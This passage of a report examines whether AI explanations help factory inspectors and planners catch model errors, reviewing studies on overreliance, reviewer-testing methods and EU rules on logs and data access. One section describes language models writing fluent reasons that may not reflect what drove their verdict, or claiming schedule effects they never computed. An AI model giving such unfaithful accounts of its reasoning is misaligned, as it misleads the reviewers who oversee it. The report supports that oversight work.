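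Planners also want to know whether a valid schedule is a good one. Fok and Weld consider a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the nearest. They expect that drawing the path to the recommended exit wouldn't help people, but drawing the shortest path to each exit would. They didn't test this, and people would still have to trust that each path was the shortest one to its exit. Similarly, a planner can see on the chart that no machine is double-booked, but needs to see other schedules to judge whether this one is good. A contrastive explanation gives the planner one other schedule to compare.

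Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions and accept that faithful explanations may teach people over time what an AI can do. Faithfulness also matters when a reviewer wants to use the model's reasons as evidence of an error. If a model rejects a housing because of a paint dot, only a faithful map will show the inspector that the rejection was not based on damage.

### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

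Many early studies found that explanations raised people's accuracy, but the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) removed this advantage in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by choosing tasks on which the AI and people were about equally accurate.

The researchers recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. One group worked alone, one saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted influential words or phrases for reviews and a short written argument for law questions.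 Participants earned money for each correct answer and learned after each item whether they had been right.

On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. When they also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they were right 88% of the time, which is not a statistically significant difference from 89%. In the other two tasks, explanations also didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone.

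The averages combined two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and law questions it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, accuracy when the AI was wrong rose by 5% instead. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could see the AI's mistakes about books themselves, and suggest that they learned to rely on it less.

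A factory could easily mistake the first effect for better review. In a made-up example, a model judges 950 of 1,000 parts correctly, and adding an explanation makes reviewers accept its output more often, whether it is right or wrong:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted (of 950) | 855 (90%) | 902 (95%) |
| Wrong outputs overruled (of 50) | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) |
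| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 885 | 922 |

Reviewers make 37 more correct decisions but catch a third fewer of the model's errors. If those errors are missed defects, the factory ships ten more defective parts.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters who had various kinds of help from a model with raters who had none. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its judgment along with evidence and reasoning had about 54% lower odds of giving the right label than raters without help. For a rater who would be right 70% of the time alone, this would mean a drop to about 52%.

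Raters who saw the wrong judgment with only a confidence figure also did significantly worse, with odds about 30% lower. With the judgment alone, the drop was not statistically significant, but it may have been almost as large as with the confidence figure. The results are therefore stronger evidence that detailed support can mislead people than that showing the judgment alone is safe.

### Averages over many experiments

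The result of a single experiment depends heavily on the task, so researchers also combine results from many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) later reanalysed the same experiments to see whether participants had a chance to learn.

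Both report Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread. A value of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The table compares people working with an AI to the baseline in the second column, and a negative value means the combination did worse.

| Experiments | Baseline | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
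| All | People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All | The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than the AI | The better of people and AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | The better of people and AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Explanations, no feedback | The better of people and AI | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | The better of people and AI | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

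People usually did better with AI help, but on average the factory would have done better still by using only the person or only the AI, whichever was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of adding an explanation or a confidence figure.

How well people and an AI did together depended on which was better at the task alone. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues cite, an AI was 73% accurate at telling fake hotel reviews from real ones and people were 55% accurate, and together they reached 69%. At classifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment. Models have improved a lot since June 2023, so a factory today is more likely to have a model that beats its reviewers, and the combination did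 worst when the AI was better than the people.

Berger and colleagues offer a more hopeful reading. The typical experiment gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. With feedback as well, the combination tended to do better, although the interval includes zero. Feedback may teach people which explanations tend to go with errors.

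None of the studies varied feedback within one experiment, so some other difference between them may explain the results. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues fits the pattern, since participants received feedback and did better than either the AI or people working alone. But they did equally well without explanations.

Factory reviewers often get little feedback on their decisions. Nobody may notice if an inspector rejects a good board and it goes to scrap, and a complaint about a defective board they approved may arrive months later and never reach the inspector.

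Newer reviews find modest benefits. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that explanations added only a small gain over AI support alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller still. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of heatmap studies, found that benefits were less common in tasks that focused on the image than in those that focused on the AI. Results depended heavily on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on features of the explanation.

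Most of these experiments asked people to choose between given answers, which is closer to inspection than to planning. Some controlled tests cover parts of a planner's job, including the Terranova test and the demand experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues. But Terranova's tool also proposed the repairs, and the demand experiments didn't explain the algorithm's reasoning, so neither shows whether explaining a model's schedule helps a planner find a mistake in it.

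Such a test would need a fair way to score planners. Suppose a planner accepts a sound schedule from the AI, and then a machine unexpectedly breaks down. A score based on the outcome would count this as relying too much on the AI. Fok and Weld propose asking instead whether the person accepted the AI's advice when the AI could be expected to do better than they would. By that standard, the planner was right to accept the schedule.

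### Reasons written by a language model

Written explanations are the hardest kind to judge, because a fluent sentence can sound just as convincing when it is false. A factory can get them from a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. Typically, the software turns the photograph into tokens, as a vision transformer does, and gives them to the model with a question, such as whether the board is defective and why. The model then writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each piece according to its probability given the image and the text so far.

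If the model writes the verdict before the reason, the probability of the whole answer is:

P(verdict and reason | image) = P(verdict | image) × P(reason | image, verdict)

If the model writes "defective" before it gives a reason, the text of the reason cannot have affected the verdict. Both may come from the same feature of the image, but the procedure does not guarantee this. An engineer can ask for the reason first, so that the verdict depends partly on it. The verdict still depends on the image too, and the written reason may leave out what most affected the verdict.

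The reason a model gives can therefore be wrong about the board, or correct about the board but not what the model based its decision on. An inspector may notice that a pin the model reported as lifted is flat. But if the pin is lifted, the inspector can't tell whether the model reacted to the pin or to a dark patch at the edge of the picture.

Text also makes more claims than a heatmap. Take the sentence "Pin 3 is lifted because there was too little solder paste, so the joint will fail":

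| Claim | What the reviewer needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The problem is at pin 3 | The photograph |
| The pin is lifted | A side view or the board itself |
| There was too little paste | The measurement taken before soldering |
| The lack of paste lifted the pin | Records of many similar boards |
| The joint will fail | An electrical or stress test, or time |

A heatmap corresponds roughly to the first claim. An inspector who confirms that claim may also accept the other four, including a wrong cause that leads an engineer to adjust the wrong machine.

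In scheduling, a language model might write that order 17 is late because the packaging machine is full until Thursday, and that moving the order forward would delay three others. The planner can check the first claim in the machine's calendar. Checking the second requires running the solver again, and the language model can make that claim without having run it.

An engineer can test such a model by giving it photographs of good boards with the verdict already filled in as "defective". If it writes equally specific reasons for these, its reasons are poor evidence of a defect. The engineer can also cover the lifted pin with the same area from a photograph of a good board, as in the test for heatmaps. If the model still describes a lifted pin, it isn't reading that part of the image correctly.

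In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law questions with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, people who read an argument for its answer did worse than people who saw only its confidence. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand because in 2021 they found no software that could write reasonable ones. They shortened a textbook's explanation of each right answer and composed an equally polished argument for each wrong one. Language models can now write such arguments.

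### Higher ratings for understanding and trust

In August 2026, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel recruited 128 people online for the experiment in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*. Participants looked at graphics that explained an AI model's behaviour in seven scenarios, including credit risk, bike rental and the circuit-board heatmap from Siemens. Everyone saw each graphic once by itself and once with a text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Half saw the versions with text first.

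After each graphic, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood how the model worked and whether they trusted its prediction. With the text, the average rating rose from 3.61 to 3.96 for understanding and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust. Understanding ratings rose most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points. Results were similar among the 75 people who passed every attention check and in an earlier test with 63 people and an older language model.

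Neither rating measures accuracy. Participants didn't have to decide whether the board was defective or show that they understood the model, for example by predicting its score for another board. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have created an illusion of understanding.

Trusting outputs more helps only when they are correct. An explanation that makes people trust every output more would raise the average trust rating, but could also make them miss more of the model's errors. In a task with beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues reported that 70% of participants found the AI useful when experts had written the explanations and the display adapted to the AI's confidence, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence, but the two groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly.

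The circuit-board text also gave participants a reason for trust unrelated to the board in front of them. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any known improvements in accuracy, and the text ended by citing the gains at Siemens. The text also said that scores below 90 are rejected, although at Siemens such a score was a warning and the worker made the decision. Having another group read a fluent but wrong text would have shown whether the ratings depended on the text being right. Truss and colleagues recommend that future studies test comprehension, error detection and actual reliance.

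### Changing what the reviewer sees, and when

Factories can also change the screen to reduce overreliance. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a page of design guidance, warns that such measures can backfire and advises testing them with the system's actual users. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a design suited to such tests, showing the AI's prediction and its explanation in separate stages to measure the effect of each.

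Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the model's, so that its output doesn't steer their first look at the part. Fok and Weld describe such methods as improving accuracy but making the work slower, harder or less satisfying.

An inspector may have time to judge each board before seeing the model's answer. Judging 1,000 boards at five seconds each takes about 83 minutes. If the inspector then disagrees with the model on 100 boards, spending ten more seconds on each adds about 17 minutes. But judging first doesn't ensure that people combine their own judgment with the model's well. In the house-price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, people made their own estimates first and still missed more than half of the possible improvement.

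Before looking at the solver's plan, a planner could note when the few orders they are most worried about should finish, then compare those dates with the plan, since they can't schedule all 84 orders by hand.

Showing the model's confidence takes little work. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the confidence without explanations did as well as people who saw both. The confidence has to be calibrated, so that outputs with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found that their AI's raw confidence was unreliable and corrected it with separate data.

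A factory also has to account for how rare defects are. Suppose engineers calibrate a model on images, half of which show defects, and it gives a board a 90% chance of being defective. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds of a defect by nine. On a line where one board in 1,000 is defective, the odds are then 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%, so an inspector who reads "90%" on the screen would greatly overestimate the risk.

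Explanations on request save time on easy cases, but reviewers have to know when to ask. Aharari proposes a screen that shows only the verdict when the model's confidence is above 90% and adds subtle marks when confidence is between 60% and 90%. Below 60%, or below 90% if a mistake would be serious, the screen shows the full evidence automatically. Operators can also open the evidence themselves. Aharari outlines how to evaluate the design but does not report testing it.

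This rule is weakest when the model is confident but wrong. If the model approves a defective part with 95% confidence, the reviewer gets the least evidence, even when the mistake would be serious. Bansal and colleagues tested a related design that explained a second possible answer only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in uncertain cases, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve. They may have become suspicious without knowing the right answer, and they still had to find the AI's confident mistakes on their own.

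To measure whether reviewers catch errors, a factory can mix items with known answers into their normal work, a method called seeding. Measuring overreliance requires some items that the model got wrong, such as images of boards that it approved and a customer later returned. The screen should show the model's original score and heatmap for each item. Because seeded items can be stored images, no defective board has to go back on the line.

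Measuring an inspector's detection rate precisely takes time. If one image in 200 is seeded and each image takes five seconds to review, an inspector needs about 14 hours to see 50 seeded images. Finding 45 of the 50 would suggest a detection rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. With only ten seeded images and nine found, the range would be about 60% to 98%. Seeding may also keep inspectors more alert than they would otherwise be, because it makes defects more common. On a line with one defect per 1,000 boards, adding one seeded defect per 200 makes defects about six times as frequent.

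Seeded items can also give reviewers the feedback they usually lack, if the screen shows the right answer straight after each decision. For planners, seeded errors are safer in training sessions than in live work, where someone might release a faulty schedule to the shop floor. An engineer could take an old plan, remove a cleaning time or enter an outdated due date, and see whether the planner finds the error with and without an explanation.

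## What rules and contracts entitle a reviewer to see

A factory can replay an old decision, or test its reviewers on past errors, only if it can get the images, scores and settings involved. When a vendor holds them, the factory needs a legal right or a contract to get them. The European Union (EU) has detailed rules, but they don't give inspectors or planners a general right to an explanation of a single output, and the strictest ones don't cover most inspection and scheduling systems.

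### Which factory systems are high-risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, or a safety component of such a product, or because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruiting or managing workers. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified what counts as a safety component and postponed the duties.

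| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection for cosmetic defects | No | Quality control unrelated to safety |
| Vision model that stops a press to protect a worker | Yes, if machinery law requires an outside assessment | Its purpose is to prevent injury |
| Scheduler that orders jobs on machines | No | Neither a safety component nor a use in Annex III |
| Scheduler that assigns work by employees' behaviour or traits | Yes | Annex III includes this use |

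Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, such as a model that looks for scratches on phone cases, is not a safety component. But a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that checks brake discs for cracks is harder to classify. A missed crack could injure someone, yet the inspection station isn't part of the brake, and the other conditions for high-risk status still apply. A factory that uses such a model needs legal advice and shouldn't assume that the label "quality control" exempts it.

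The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may eventually help, but it dates from May, before the Omnibus became law. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, only the AI Act's own definition of a safety component counts. A vendor therefore can't rely on a narrower definition in another product law.

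The high-risk rules don't cover a job scheduler just because a bad plan would cost the factory millions, but a small change can bring it under them, such as recording how quickly each technician prepares a machine and giving the difficult jobs to the fastest. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, Annex III covers task allocation based on individual behaviour, traits or characteristics. Assigning jobs only by who is on shift would probably not count.

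Having a planner approve every assignment doesn't remove the high-risk label. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* reports that the Commission wants these exemptions read narrowly. They also don't cover systems that profile people, and a record of each technician's speed is likely to count as profiling.

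### New dates, and a different route for machinery

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, the Omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for safety components and products. The work-assignment scheduler is an Annex III use, so the earlier date applies to it.

Older designs may be exempt from the duties for longer. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A factory could buy a work-assignment system in 2029 that is exempt because the vendor sold the first copy in 2027.

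The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, the part of the AI Act's product list to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The articles that no longer apply directly to machinery include those on logging, information, human oversight and deployers' duties. The Commission must instead add corresponding health and safety requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

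The new machinery requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on logging, information and oversight, so the maker of the press-stopping system will probably have to build in similar features. But the Commission doesn't have to carry over Article 26, which sets out the duties of the factory using the system. General workplace safety law still applies to the factory.

Nobody can review the model's decision to stop a press before it takes effect, because the worker's hand would be under the press before the review was finished. Reviewers can only examine stops and near misses afterwards, so they depend on the logs.

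### What four articles of the AI Act require

Under the AI Act, the provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. A factory that builds its own system is usually both.

| Article | Main requirement | Explanation of a single output? | Access to its inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system automatically records relevant events | No | Only for remote biometric identification |
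| 13, information | The provider supplies instructions on accuracy, limits and interpretation | No | No, only a description of suitable inputs where appropriate |
| 14, oversight | People can interpret, override and stop the system | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| 26, deployers | The factory assigns trained reviewers and keeps logs | No | Only if the logs contain them |

*Article 12, EU AI Act* requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that find a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match and the people who verified it.

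The legislators didn't require the same for work assignment, so a vendor could log that its system gave technician 12 the job on machine 4 at 6:00 without logging the setup times behind the choice. A regulator might object that nobody can trace how the system works from those entries, but the article doesn't clearly forbid this kind of log.

Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". If the system has no such ability, the vendor has nothing to describe. The instructions also cover the system in general, so a planner won't find the reason for a particular assignment in them.

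Article 14 gives the best argument for a right to an explanation. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available, and to stay aware of the danger of overreliance. The EXPLAIN Project presents Articles 13 and 14 as requirements for explainability.

Suppose the planner's screen shows "technician 12: 0.82". The planner might interpret this number correctly just by knowing that it is a calibrated estimate of the chance of finishing on time. One could also argue that nobody can interpret it without knowing what produced it. The first reading seems closer to the text of Article 14, which mentions interpretation tools only as an example and requires its measures only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. The question will probably stay open at least until the duties apply.

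Article 26 requires the factory to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A planner who must release a schedule within a minute and needs a manager's permission to change it would be unlikely to meet that standard. The factory must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. But keeping the vendor's logs longer won't help a reviewer if they contain no inputs.

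Article 86 of the Act gives the right to an explanation to the person whom a decision affects. A technician who receives only night shifts might be able to use it if the effect on them is serious enough. The employer would then have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The planner who approved the shifts has no such right against the vendor, so the employer may have to give an explanation that it can't get from the vendor.

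The most relevant duty for inspection and job scheduling is weaker and covers AI systems of every risk level. Companies that provide or use AI must support their staff's "AI literacy", though the Omnibus clarifies that they needn't guarantee any particular level of literacy. Teaching inspectors that a heatmap can mark the wrong place would be a sensible way to meet this duty.

### Draft rules for drug factories

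Drug factories may soon have more specific guidance. NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the EU and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, published a draft annex on AI for their guides to good manufacturing practice. PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers models trained on data and used where they directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It could cover a model that rejects chipped tablets, but it would not cover the solver at the Pfizer site, which was not trained on data.

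The draft allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It rules out language models for critical tasks. For the models it does allow, these provisions bear most on review:

| Subject | What the draft expects |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | During testing, the system records which features contributed to a decision, using SHAP, LIME or heatmaps where applicable. Someone reviews them before approving the test results. |
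| Confidence | During testing, the system logs its confidence for each output where applicable. If confidence is very low, the factory considers having the model answer "undecided". |
| Human review | If the factory tested the model less because an operator makes the decision, it keeps records of the review. The operator may have to check every output. |
| Suppliers | The factory has and reviews the documentation even if a supplier trained the model. |
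| Changes | The factory assesses whether any change to the model, the process or the physical objects it judges calls for a new test. |

(LIME imitates the complex model with a simple one.)

Annex 22 comes closer than the AI Act to requiring explanations, but only during testing, not on the production line. An engineer might examine heatmaps of 500 rejected test tablets while the inspector on the line never sees one. The engineer's review is useful, but the engineer can still approve a plausible heatmap that doesn't reflect how the model reached its decision, or miss a misleading cue that nobody suspects.

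The provisions on human performance may do more to improve review. If a factory tests a model less thoroughly because an operator will check its outputs, the factory should monitor that operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. The model must also do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory needs to have measured how well that process works. For example, if inspectors now find 92% of chipped tablets, a model that finds 90% isn't good enough.

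These provisions may still change. The consultation ended in October 2025. Scilife, a software supplier, says European inspectors aim to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), updated in October 2026, still describes the annex as a draft. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents opposed a blanket ban on technologies such as language models and wanted rules based on the risk of each use.

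Because PIC/S has members outside the EU, the final annex could influence inspections elsewhere. In the United States, Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) attributes slow AI adoption in drug manufacturing to uncertainty and a lack of AI-specific rules. Older American rules on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, require time-stamped audit trails and forbid changes that hide earlier entries, so a corrected stock count in a regulated record should not erase the count a program used. They don't require anyone to explain a model's output.

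### Data from connected machines

For ordinary inspection, the EU's Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), may be more useful than the AI Act because it applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It gives the user of a connected product access to the data that its use generates, and it expressly includes industrial machinery. The user is whoever owns, rents or leases the machine or receives its related services. The right therefore belongs to the factory, and an inspector depends on the employer to pass the data on.

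Most of the Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. According to Osborne Clarke's *Access to and sharing of data with third parties*, access must be free and in a machine-readable format, with the information needed to interpret the data. Machines that come onto the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to make the data accessible.

The law covers raw data and data that a machine has lightly processed to make them usable, but generally not conclusions that proprietary software draws from them. Applied to an inspection machine, this probably gives the following results:

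| Data | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the picture, machine status, fault messages | Yes | The machine generates them during use |
| Original camera frame | Probably | It is raw sensor data |
| Shrunken or cropped image | Uncertain | It is processed data, but the machine may not let anyone retrieve it |
| Measured position of a part | Probably | The law gives position as an example of a measured quantity |
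| Anomaly score, defect class, heatmap | Probably not | Proprietary software infers them |
| The model's learned weights | No | Using the machine doesn't generate them |

A vendor might argue that the Data Act doesn't cover camera images, because it excludes "content", such as audiovisual material. But the exclusion aims to keep the market for sensor-equipped products separate from the market for content that intellectual property rights often protect. An automatic photograph of a solder joint is much more like a sensor reading than a film. A factory should still name the images in its contract, because resolving a dispute could take longer than the investigation it needs them for.

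The manufacturer's design can also limit access. Product data include only what the manufacturer designed to be retrievable, so a camera that deletes each frame after calculating a score may leave no picture to request. The factory might receive a record that the machine rejected a board at 10:42, but not the picture or the score of 84.

Planners get less from the Data Act. They can use it to obtain machine status data, but a scheduling program isn't a machine. The program might count as a "related service" if it exchanges data with a machine and sends commands that affect how the machine works. A program that only draws a chart for the planner probably doesn't count, in which case access to its objective weights and solver file would depend on the contract.

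In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Data Act. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) sets them out article by article. A factory should check the current wording before it relies on any of these rights.

### When the vendor claims a trade secret

A vendor can't refuse access just by calling the data a trade secret. According to Eduverse's *Access by design and the user data-access and sharing rights*, the vendor must tell the factory before they sign a contract whether the data contains its trade secrets. The two sides then agree on protective measures, such as limiting who may open the files. If the factory doesn't agree to the necessary measures, the vendor can withhold the secret data.

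Even with protective measures in place, a vendor may refuse access in exceptional cases if it shows that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage (Article 4(8), reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). It must decide case by case and justify the refusal to the factory in writing. For example, a camera maker that argues its raw frames reveal a new lighting method would have to show why a confidentiality agreement and a locked server wouldn't protect the method. It couldn't use this argument to withhold the time of each picture.

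The rules also protect the factory's data from the vendor. Inspection images can reveal a factory's defect rate or a product that it hasn't announced. Under the provisions that DATUREX quotes, the vendor may use the factory's non-personal data only under a contract, and may not use them to learn about production methods in a way that could harm the factory's commercial position. If the vendor wants to train its next model on the factory's images, the factory can ask for replay or cheaper storage in return.

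### What to put in the contract

The Data Act leaves scores, preparation steps and old model versions largely to negotiation, and factories outside the EU may have to negotiate for the images as well. The best time is before the purchase, when the vendor still wants the order. A decision snapshot is only complete if the contract covers all five of these items:

| Term | What the vendor should provide |
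|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Every original image or planning record, with its time and settings, for accepted items as well as rejected ones |
| Description of preprocessing | The cropping, resizing and filtering steps in order, and the image or solver file that results |
| Scores | The unrounded score of every decision, its meaning and the threshold at the time |
| Version history | A version number on each decision, a dated list of changes, and notice before each update |
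| Replay | A way to run the version used on a given date with the stored inputs and settings |

Most of this doesn't require the vendor to reveal its model. For replay, the vendor can supply a sealed program that takes an image and returns a score, or it can run the test on its own computers while factory staff watch. Engineers should also get permission to submit altered images, because the licence may otherwise forbid tests such as covering a crack and running the model again.

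The contract should specify who stores the data, for how long and who pays. A line that photographs 10,000 boards a day at 48 megabytes each would fill about 87 terabytes in six months, though lossless compression would reduce this. Six months may be too short. If customers can return a board for two years, the factory needs to keep the board's image and a working copy of the model version that classified it for at least that long.

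If the vendor promises that past decisions can be replayed, the factory can easily test this before making the final payment by choosing 100 past decisions at random and having the vendor reproduce them. If all 100 scores match, the true share of failures is probably below 3%. The test should include decisions from before the last software update, since the vendor is most likely to have trouble with those.

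The AI Act strengthens a factory's position if it builds a high-risk system around a bought model. The factory then counts as the system's provider and must have a written agreement with the supplier on the information and technical access the factory needs to comply with the law. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine. The rule does not apply if the supplier offers a component other than a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence.

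A factory can also become the provider by changing what a system is for, for example by adding technicians' speeds to a job scheduler. The original vendor then has to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A planner should therefore have someone read the contract before adding data to a system.
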